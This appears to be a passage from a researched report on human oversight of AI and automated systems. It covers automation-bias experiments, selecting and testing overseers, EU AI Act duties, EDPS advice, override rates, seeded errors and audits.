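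The cues in the trial are described as a nudge, which usually means a change in how choices are presented, but a traffic light based on three other models is also new evidence. A physician who sees a red light knows more about that case and could do better without becoming any more inclined to question the AI. By contrast, the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's flight experiment appeared beside every directive, so people couldn't use it to decide which ones deserved their time, and it made no difference.

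The cues also move part of the oversight from the physician to the other models. If all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would be green and could make the physician more confident in a wrong diagnosis. Other models may detect errors that the researchers inserted more easily than errors ChatGPT makes by itself. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we don't know whether both are needed.

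### How the person and the conditions combine

Several experiments measured a personal characteristic and also varied the conditions, though most of them tested only one or two of each:

| Study | Personal characteristic | What the researchers varied | How the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Need for cognition | Forcing or a plain explanation | Forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more |
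| Psychiatric-risk experiment described in *AI Watchdog* | Need for cognition | Three forcing procedures | Forcing failed, particularly among people with a low need for cognition |
| Prinzel | Confidence in one's own ability | Constant or changing reliability | Less confident people monitored worse only when reliability was constant |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Preferences about applicants' gender and nationality | No AI, fair AI or generic AI | Both affected choices, and preferences mattered equally in all three conditions |
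| Beck and colleagues | Attitude to AI | Work of correcting, a bonus, early errors | Attitude and the work of correcting both affected how often people made corrections |

Beck and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they measured participants' attitudes a week before the task and assigned the working conditions at random. Participants who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures. Neither a bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures had a clear effect, and requiring participants to type in corrections changed the kind of mistakes they made more than the number. In this experiment, attitude predicted accuracy better than any of the conditions did.

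That result may not carry over to ordinary work. More than half of the participants had no attitude score, and the researchers didn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures. This did little harm because four of the seven figures were wrong. Over seven such tables, a sceptic who rejected ten percentage points more of both the right and the wrong recommendations would catch 0.4 more errors and wrongly reject 0.3 more correct figures, a small net gain. Over 1,000 claims at the insurer, where 2% of recommendations are wrong, the same sceptic would catch two more errors and wrongly reject 98 more correct recommendations.

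The conditions in these experiments were also mild. A chance of winning 75 pence is a weak test of incentives, and none of the experiments in this section compared a light caseload with a heavy one or a short shift with a long one. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, sensibly recommends "stable, healthy, and fair work conditions" for overseers, but these experiments don't show how many errors such conditions would prevent.

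It would be a mistake to look for a fixed share of oversight that depends on the person, because the share changes with the job. Take the insurer's trusting assessor, who opens 10% of files, and the wary one, who opens 60%. Suppose that a quota of 60 claims an hour cuts these figures to 5% and 10%. Out of 20 wrong recommendations, they would catch the following numbers, if both still notice 80% of the errors in the files they open:

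| | Trusting assessor | Wary assessor |
|---|---|---|
| With the quota | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Without the quota | 1.6 | 9.6 |

Replacing the trusting assessor with the wary one, or removing the quota, catches less than one extra error if done alone. Once either change has been made, the other catches eight more. These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles Buçinca and colleagues' result that the people most inclined to think gained most from a procedure that gave them an opportunity to think.

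Other changes can make the person matter less. If the software blocked a decision until the assessor had opened the file, both assessors would open every file, and they would differ only in how well they read it and whether they acted on what they found. Prinzel's experiment may be an example, since confident and less confident participants monitored about equally well when the automation's reliability kept changing. An insurer that can't easily tell wary applicants from trusting ones would have good reason to try such changes first.

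## How can organisations select people for oversight work?

Organisations can ask applicants about their attitudes to automation, test how well they do the underlying task without software, or give them a work sample in which they review a set of outputs that includes errors.

The benefit of any such test depends on how well it predicts performance in the job and how many applicants there are for each post. The standard formula is:

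$$\text{average gain} = r \times \bar{z}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between test scores and job performance, and $\bar{z}$ is how many standard deviations above the average applicant the people hired scored, on average. If scores follow a bell curve, $\bar{z}$ is 1.40 for the top 20% of applicants. Hiring them would therefore improve performance by 0.28 standard deviations if the test had a correlation of 0.2, and by 0.70 if it had a correlation of 0.5.

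| Share of applicants hired | Average standard score | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 0.41 | 1.03 |

These correlations are illustrative and don't come from any actual test of oversight. The formula also assumes that the best applicants accept the job.

Suppose the insurer's applicants would catch half of all wrong recommendations on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Hiring the top-scoring fifth would raise the share caught by about 4 points with the weaker test and 10 with the stronger one. If there are 20 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 claims and each one missed costs €500, the weaker test would save about €420 per 1,000 claims and the stronger one about €1,050. Testing five applicants per post at €100 each costs €500, so even the weaker test would pay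 for itself after about 1,200 claims, provided the people it selects don't also reject more correct recommendations.

A cheap test can therefore be worth using even if it predicts individual performance poorly. About 39% of the people hired using the weaker test would still be worse than the average applicant at catching errors, compared with about 22% using the stronger test.

### Asking about attitudes

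Questionnaires are the cheapest option, but there is only weak evidence that they predict what overseers do. They are also easy to fake, since applicants who think monitoring the software is a waste of time are unlikely to say so.

Faking answers on a questionnaire does the most damage when an employer hires only the top scorers. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 posts and 25 of them give the ideal answer to every question. All 20 hires will come from those 25. If they are no more watchful than the average applicant, the employer gains nothing from the questionnaire, even if it works well among people who answer honestly.

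Even if applicants answered honestly, an employer would have to know which attitude to look for. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and then 40 with the help of a simulated facial-recognition system, which gave the correct answer for 38 of them. Their average accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. Those who trusted the system more, relative to their confidence in themselves, tended to do better with its help (a correlation of 0.29).

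Beck and colleagues found the opposite with emissions tables, probably in large part because four of the seven figures were wrong. Someone who accepted everything would have scored 43% on those tables but 95% in the face-matching experiment, more than the average participant scored. The attitude to look for therefore depends on how often the employer's software is wrong. Selecting for trust also has a drawback, because a reviewer who trusts the software completely does no better than the software alone.

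People's stated trust may not match how they respond to advice. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, volunteers said they distrusted human identifications more than computer ones, but both influenced their judgements equally. Asking applicants how good they are at the task is not much more useful. In Carragher and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence in their ability to match faces barely correlated with how well they had just done it (0.09).

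### Testing ability in the task

Face matching is the best-studied case for selecting on ability, and people vary widely in this skill. In *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 people took a standard face-recognition test, and the best recognisers agreed most with facial-recognition algorithms. The better recognisers matched the algorithms' similarity judgements at least 15% more often, depending on the algorithm, according to the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* David Dobolyi, the lead author, told CU Boulder Today that organisations need a measure of how good a person is at the task, just as they do for an AI model.

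That is sensible advice, but the study measured agreement with algorithms, not the ability to catch their errors. A reviewer whose judgments of faces closely match the algorithm's could be fooled by the same lookalikes. A police force choosing people to review algorithmic matches should therefore give them a test that includes pairs its own algorithm gets wrong.

The ability that seems most relevant to a task isn't always the best one to test for. In *Domain-General Object Recognition Predicts Human Ability to Tell Real From AI-Generated Faces*, Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2026) found that general object recognition ability was a better predictor of who could spot AI-generated faces than face recognition ability.

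Selection matters more if training doesn't work, and the evidence on short face-matching courses is discouraging. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) tested four courses that police, passport and other agencies use. Three of them, two one-hour online courses and a half-day course, did not improve accuracy. Yet 93% of the Australian government agency staff who took the half-day course believed they had improved.

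After a three-day course for a British police service, trainees improved on a standard test, reaching 93%. But on pairs resembling their casework, they scored 72%, compared with 71% for students who hadn't taken the course.

Experience doesn't seem to help much either. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, length of service did not predict officers' accuracy, perhaps because they rarely find out whether their decisions were right. But forensic facial examiners, who compare images slowly and feature by feature, outperform novices. Towler and colleagues suggest that examiners may have more natural talent, or that they benefit from longer training and mentoring. Some people may therefore be able to learn the skill, but an agency choosing between a half-day course and a recruitment test would probably get better results from the test.

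In Carragher and colleagues' study, accuracy without the software correlated at 0.37 with accuracy when using it, which had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points. Hiring the top fifth on the unaided test should therefore raise aided accuracy by about 3.6 points (0.37 × 1.40 × 6.9), from 91.3% to 94.9%, though this estimate is rough because many scores were close to 100%. The reviewers would then be about as accurate as the software alone, which was right 95% of the time.

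Choosing skilled people may not be enough, because they also have to use their skill when the software gives an answer. Three participants made no mistakes on the 40 pairs they judged alone, but made one, two and three mistakes on the 40 they judged with help. The second set contained different faces, so some of the difference could be luck. A few participants got every pair right with the software's help, so some people can evidently improve on it. To find them, an employer would have to test applicants with the software.

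### Work samples with errors in them

Organisations can use a work sample, which gives applicants a version of the job. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a proposal from November 2026, describes one for people who work with AI assistants. In its checking tasks, candidates correct an AI-written draft into which a program has inserted errors. The draft also contains surprising but true statements. To pass, candidates must both catch the errors and leave the correct content alone, and doing very well on one doesn't make up for failing the other.

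The second requirement matters because real work contains many more correct outputs than a test does. Suppose the insurer tests two applicants on 60 recommendations, 20 of them wrong:

| | Applicant X | Applicant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught in the test | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Correct recommendations rejected in the test | 16 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Expected catches in 1,000 real claims, 20 of them wrong | 16 | 13 |
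| Expected wrongful rejections in 1,000 real claims | 392 | 98 |

A test that counted only the errors caught would favour X, who catches three more errors per 1,000 claims but also rejects 294 more correct recommendations.

Under the proposal, candidates submit their work and then answer questions about its contents with the AI switched off. This would help to identify people who clicked through the material without taking it in. Speed doesn't count towards the score, because a candidate who submits the AI's draft unread will always be the fastest.

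The main difficulty is that candidates may get the AI to do the checking as well. In trial runs, the researchers gave a current language model a draft containing errors, along with the source material, and it corrected every error in all 15 runs. A candidate who pasted in both documents would have passed with no skill at checking. If *c* is the chance of passing a task this way, a test needs (1 + *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*) times as many tasks to measure people of middling ability with the same precision. If *c* is one half, the test needs three times as many tasks. The insurer could avoid the problem by testing applicants without a chatbot, as long as they won't use one in the job.

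The evidence for this test comes only from simulations. In one set of 155 runs simulating a candidate who copies the AI's answer, one run reached the passing standard. Nobody has yet shown that real candidates who pass do better work afterwards. The institute behind the proposal is developing the test commercially.

Work samples in general have a better record. The proposal cites research ranking them among the more valid predictors of job performance, although estimates vary. It also cites evidence that doing well on one task only weakly predicts doing well on another. An insurer should therefore use many short, varied cases, such as forged invoices and misread handwriting, rather than one long case.

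A work sample also can't fully measure disposition, because applicants know that somebody is watching and that the test probably contains errors. It shows who can find errors when they try, but a person who would open 10% of files on the job may open all of them in the test. Employers could get closer to ordinary behaviour by adding competing work and a time limit, so that applicants have to choose what to check.

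Aviation employers have long tested applicants on related skills. In 2006 Diana Hardmeier, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger reported that airport baggage screeners were better at detecting prohibited items if their employer had selected them with an X-ray object-recognition test. The test measures ability, specifically how well people recognise objects that are rotated or hidden behind others. Catrin Hasse and Carmen Bruder, at the German Aerospace Center, have studied eye movements as a way to identify future pilots and air traffic controllers who monitor automation well. Eye movements come closer to disposition than a score for errors caught, because they show where people look before anything has gone wrong, but they would still only show how applicants monitor during a test.

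### How well people override in real jobs

Field data avoid this limitation because they cover months or years of ordinary work. The most informative study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

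Some judges release more people than others, so simply comparing misconduct rates would mix up leniency and skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. In signal-detection terms, they held the threshold roughly constant and compared sensitivity.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

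These estimates depend on predicting how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers could make these predictions because defendants were assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone. The results were similar when the researchers made different assumptions or counted only certain kinds of misconduct.

The differences between judges also lasted. For the 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with performance in the second half, after an adjustment for chance. This is some of the best evidence that people differ consistently in how well they oversee a system in a real job. But the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the result doesn't show that the better judges were more willing to question it.

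The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

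A recruiter would have struggled to pick the better judges from their CVs. Years of experience, a law degree and a background as a prosecutor did not reliably predict performance. Only a background in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. That result could be due to chance, because the analysis tested several characteristics on so few judges.

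In hiring, frequent overriding seems to be a bad sign. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 445 managers at 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs. A test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and the managers could override the ratings. When they did this one standard deviation more often than average, the people they hired stayed in the job 6% to 7% less time.

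Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so some managers may have hired a yellow applicant only because the green ones had turned them down. But the result held in applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. The managers might also have had good reasons for their choices that the test missed, so the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, which suggests that the managers did not judge applicants better than the test did. Workers who stay longer aren't necessarily more productive, but for the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no clear link between overriding and productivity, and no sign that managers were giving up workers who would stay longer to get more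 productive ones.

Neither study supports choosing people because they override often. Among judges, the number of overrides had no clear relationship with quality, and hiring managers who overrode more often had worse results.

Experience is also an unreliable guide to who benefits from AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment in which 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would improve.

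Radiologists' skill without AI also did not predict how much they improved with it. When the researchers used the same cases to measure both skill and improvement, weaker radiologists appeared to gain more. But a radiologist who is unlucky on a set of cases will look poor without AI and will probably do better on the same cases the second time, even if the AI contributes nothing. When the researchers used separate cases, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. A hospital that tests software on its own staff could easily make the mistake of using the same cases for both measurements.

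The person who gains most from AI isn't necessarily the best person to oversee it. An excellent radiologist may gain nothing and still make fewer mistakes than a colleague who improved a lot. In Carragher and colleagues' experiment, better face matchers improved less with the software but were still more accurate when using it. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, which pools earlier studies, found that junior doctors using AI were less accurate than senior ones after adjusting for the type of scan. Without that adjustment, the difference was not significant. Employers should select people for how well they perform with the software rather than how much it improves their performance.

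Past performance may be the best basis for selection when an organisation already has staff doing similar work. A court could learn more from a judge's first few hundred decisions than from the judge's CV. This only works if someone eventually finds out which decisions were right.

### Unfair exclusion and legal limits

A selection test can exclude people for reasons unrelated to the job. Both the viewer's race and the race of the face affect how people judge faces, according to the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society. A test of mostly white faces could therefore give some applicants an advantage that would disappear in a job with a more varied population. The proposed work sample has a similar weakness, because its questions about the candidate's own work may favour fluent readers and writers.

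In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act allows applicants to challenge a test that disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex, even if the employer didn't intend this. The employer then has to show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. This should be easier to show for a test that samples the actual work than for a questionnaire about trusting cash machines.

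US law also restricts some tests directly. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars medical examinations before a job offer, and in 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that a personality test that could reveal mental illness was a medical examination. A short questionnaire about conscientiousness probably wouldn't count as one. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 prohibits employers from using genetic information in hiring, so they couldn't select on the gene linked to automation bias even if later research confirmed the link.

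It is unclear whether any employer selects overseers for their disposition. In the known examples, employers select for ability. London's Metropolitan Police identifies officers with exceptional face-recognition skills and gives them work that uses those skills, according to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*. Employers seldom publish their hiring tests, so some may be screening for scepticism or conscientiousness.

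### Too few errors to check the test

An employer that adopts a test should check whether it works, but most will have too little data. An assessor who handles 1,000 claims sees only about 20 wrong recommendations, and the insurer may never learn about some of them. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study averaged about 610 cases each, but their individual results were generally too imprecise to rank them reliably.

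Selection makes the problem worse, because the employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose a test has a true correlation of 0.5 with catching errors and the insurer hires only the top fifth of applicants. Their scores would be fairly similar, so the correlation among them would be only about 0.26. The insurer would need more than 110 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, even if it could measure performance perfectly. With 30 hires, it could easily conclude that a good test was useless.

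The insurer would do better to give the test to its current assessors before using it on applicants. They didn't get their jobs by passing it, so their scores should vary more than those of people hired using it. The insurer could then plant known errors in their work and see whether the high scorers catch more of them. A hospital with eight radiologists is too small to do this alone and would have to pool results with other hospitals that use the same software.

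## What must organisations give their overseers, and how can they tell that oversight works?

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. A bank that buys credit-scoring software is a deployer. Three articles of the Act deal with the people who oversee AI:

| Article | Who has the duty | What the article requires | When it applies |
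|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff | Since February 2025, with new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and enable them to stay aware of automation bias | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

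Only Article 4 applies in December 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2027 to uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The regulation did not reword Articles 14 and 26, but it lets the European Commission limit Article 14 for products where other safety laws protect people equally well.

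Many systems will stay exempt from these duties for longer. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A private employer could therefore buy recruitment software in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, if the provider first sold that model in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The insurer's claims software may never count as high-risk, because the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't mention claims.

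Until July, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required organisations to take steps to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to support its development, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. *AI literacy*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the Act's definition, which covers the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and awareness of its risks. Neither version of Article 4 requires organisations to check whether staff catch errors. The change probably matters less for oversight than it seems, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI literacy course still did much worse when the AI's advice was wrong.

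### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the drafting history doesn't explain why it names only this one. People also reject good advice, and a provider who warns only about over-reliance may encourage them to do so.

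More fundamentally, awareness may not change what people do. Students who had just heard an explanation of automation bias still followed 43% of wrong directives, and a similar briefing had no detectable effect on airline pilots. Yet a provider could presumably fulfil the duty to raise awareness with a paragraph in the manual and a notice on the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. In the Act's defence, Article 14 also requires providers to let overseers interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system, which overseers need to be able to do whether or not awareness helps them.

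Only the provider has a duty to address awareness of automation bias, although the organisation using the system has more control over the problem. If a bank makes loan officers process 60 applications an hour, they will probably accept more wrong recommendations, however well the provider designed the screen. The bank's duties under Article 26 instead concern training and authority.

Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that automation bias caused a bad decision, a regulator would need to know the right decision, and in many cases, such as choosing which applicant to hire, nobody can say for certain what that is. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable. This would help most if the standards required results, such as the share of known errors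 that overseers catch, because requiring only a better-worded notice would change little.

US rules require nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots to practise, and practice is easier to verify than awareness. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the requirements. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified abnormal events. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

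The AI Act requires overseers to be competent but, as Gan and Gan point out, doesn't say how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work. An inspector can count an overseer's shifts or a pilot's landings, but the number may not reflect the skill that matters. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the aviation regulator had no process to ensure that pilots who monitor automation can still fly well by hand, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand. A rule for radiologists might require them to read a minimum number of scans without AI each quarter and also pass an annual test with scans that the AI gets wrong.

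### The European Data Protection Supervisor's advice

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, offers more practical advice. Its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which is not legally binding, recommends stable, healthy and fair work conditions, meaning secure contracts, fair wages and reasonable hours. Its example of what to avoid is social media moderation, where subcontractors' staff often have seconds to judge disturbing material.

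Reviewers also need enough time for the particular decision. Someone can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows a traffic offence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline answers or on the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make.

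The EDPS also wants overseers to be able to override the system without fearing the consequences. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers officially had the power to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it, so the advisers lacked causal power in practice. Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, had causal power, but targets that rewarded them for the number of notices they issued discouraged them from using it.

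According to the EDPS, training should cover how the system works, examples of its failures and how to respond, the procedures for accepting and rejecting outputs, and the tools for taking back control. Overseers should also know what they are trying to achieve, including whether false alarms or missed problems do more harm, and have criteria for judging decisions with no clear right answer. The EDPS also asks that operators have expertise in the subject and intend to prevent harm and treat people fairly.

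The experiments support some of this advice much better than the rest:

| Recommendation | Support from experiments |
|---|---|
| Secure contracts, fair pay and reasonable hours | Untested as a way of catching more errors |
| Enough time for review | Indirect: people check automation less when other tasks compete for their attention |
| Freedom to override without penalty | Indirect: people corrected fewer figures when each correction took extra work |
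| Examples of system failures in training | Fairly good, but mainly for the kind of failure that people practised |
| Recording one's own answer first | Mixed |
| A clear goal for the overseer | Some: accountability for accuracy helped students, while accountability for speed did not |
| Expertise in the subject | Some: very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better, but still got over half of those cases wrong |
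| Fitting intentions | Untested |

The EDPS says that exposure to failures can reduce automation bias, and cites the Berlin experiment. In that experiment, practice with missed alarms helped students with later missed alarms but not with wrong diagnoses. An organisation that follows the advice should therefore expose its overseers to both kinds of failure.

Good working conditions are worth providing despite the lack of evidence that they improve oversight. Researchers can easily test a warning in an hour, but to test secure contracts they might have to give them to half of a workforce for a year. Fair pay and reasonable hours benefit staff whether or not they improve oversight. Overseers' intentions are harder to address, because no hiring test reliably measures them. Removing targets like Robodebt's is probably more practical than trying to recruit people who will ignore them.

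### Similar systems in different organisations

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how organisations have prepared people to use automated systems. Its example of minimal preparation is Tesla, whose drivers could receive new driver-assistance features through a software update with written notes and no test. The US road-safety regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. When Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023, it added more prominent alerts and could suspend the feature for inattentive drivers, but drivers still did not have to read about the changes.

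Airbus aircraft have limits that the pilot can't exceed, while Boeing has traditionally let the pilot override such limits, and both designs have good safety records. Airlines also train their pilots thoroughly, but training can fall behind the software. Boeing added software to the 737 Max that could push the nose down, without adequately explaining it to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people. This suggests that organisations should retrain overseers when the software changes, even if their job officially stays the same.

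The US Army and Navy make the best comparison because their Patriot and AEGIS air-defence systems work very similarly. Both can identify aircraft, recommend targets and fire with or without human approval. The Army's guidance made automatic operation the default for Patriot, and critics said its training relied on rote drills. In 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed three people in coalition aircraft. In some of the incidents, the system was not in fully automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the wrong identification.

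The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help to identify each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and the crew seem not to have taken in what the display showed.

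A few notorious disasters can't establish which approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues don't report how often each service identified aircraft correctly, and the crews faced different threats. The Patriot cases do show that requiring a person's approval can add very little protection if training and doctrine teach that person to approve quickly.

### Dividing the work of oversight

A person who reviews one case at a time can't easily see that a system is getting worse. Suppose the error rate of the insurer's software rises from 2% to 4%. An assessor who opens 100 files and notices 80% of errors would find an average of 1.6 errors before the change and 3.2 afterwards. Finding three errors would be weak evidence of a change, because the assessor had about a 22% chance of finding three or more even before it. If 20 assessors pooled their results, the expected number would rise from 32 to 64,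 which an analyst would almost certainly notice.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* therefore proposes three layers of oversight, which it illustrates with software that looks for bleeding in brain scans:

- Real-time overseers deal with individual outputs. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report.
- Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases. A clinical safety officer or developer monitors whether the software is becoming less accurate, and can have it retrained or restrict its use.
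- Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. A compliance officer might use patients' complaints to require changes to the software.

One person can have several of these roles, and people in different layers need to communicate. A radiologist who keeps overriding the same kind of error should report it, because otherwise each colleague has to discover it separately.

The framework includes a template for recording who does what. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two people were officially responsible for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other. It is useful to discover this on paper, but nobody has yet tested whether organisations that complete the template catch more errors.

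### What an override rate leaves out

The easiest measure of oversight is how often people override the system. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of further domestic violence. Officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Suppose that reviewers of some other system also accept 950 out of 1,000 recommendations. Their oversight could be excellent, useless or even harmful:

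| What the reviewers do | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override exactly the wrong ones | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Override at random | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Catch a quarter of a poor system's errors | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Catch every error of an excellent system but also doubt good advice | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0 |

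The 95% figure is a good reason to investigate VioGén, but it doesn't show whether officers defer too much. Later events would not fully settle the question either. If police protect a woman whom the system rated as high-risk and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

Override rates are more useful for comparing operators. If an insurer assigns claims at random and one assessor overrides 1% of recommendations while colleagues override 5%, a manager should look at that assessor's files. But the manager can't assume the assessor is careless, because the colleagues might be rejecting good recommendations.

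### Planting known errors

An organisation that seeds errors among the recommendations knows which ones are wrong, so it can calculate the share that reviewers catch. It has to intercept the seeded cases before they affect a customer. It also has to check overrides of real cases, because seeded errors don't show how many correct recommendations reviewers reject.

The number of seeded errors limits what the organisation can learn about one person. An assessor who catches 10 out of 20 has a measured catch rate of 50%, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With 20 seeded errors for each of 20 assessors, the margin for the team is only about five points. A manager could therefore use a month of results to judge the procedure, but would need much longer to rank the staff.

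The errors must also resemble those the software makes. In the experiment with emissions tables, participants caught simple slips much more often than figures that broke the rules about what to count. A test with only wrong digits would have made their oversight look far better than it was.

Seeded errors may improve checking as well as measure it. At the insurer, adding one seeded error for every real one would cut the chance that an assessor opens 50 files without finding an error from about 45% to about 20%. More importantly, the organisation can tell people what they missed. The trusting assessor who opens only 10% of files would catch one or two of 20 seeded errors and learn of the other 18 or so.

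Airports test their screeners with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons or bombs into X-ray images of bags at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed them. The EDPS recommends the idea for keeping overseers alert but gives no figures on how much it improves the detection of real threats. Airports would struggle to produce such figures, because real bombs are extremely rare and some missed knives are never discovered.

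Laboratory research gives some reason to expect seeding to help. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that volunteers in an artificial screening task missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one in a hundred did. In experiments Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, short periods of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep searching well when targets became rare again. Rarity had mainly made people need more evidence before reporting a target, and had not made them worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Seeding may therefore also increase false alarms, so an organisation should measure both misses and false alarms.

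### Audits and second reviewers

An audit can estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose the insurer's assessors override 50 recommendations out of 1,000, and an auditor finds that ten of those overrides were correct. The auditor then examines 200 of the 950 accepted recommendations and finds two errors. This suggests that the assessors missed about 9.5 errors across all 950 and caught about half of the total. But with only two errors found, the real number missed could easily be anywhere from 2 to about 31, so the assessors could have caught between about 24% and 83% of the errors. Seeded errors can give a more precise estimate with less work, but audits can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

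The EDPS suggests examining more of the cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, while still sampling from every group of people affected. It also wants auditors to look at the interface, the training and whether the workplace culture encourages people to challenge the system. Audits after the fact cannot prevent harm the system has already caused.

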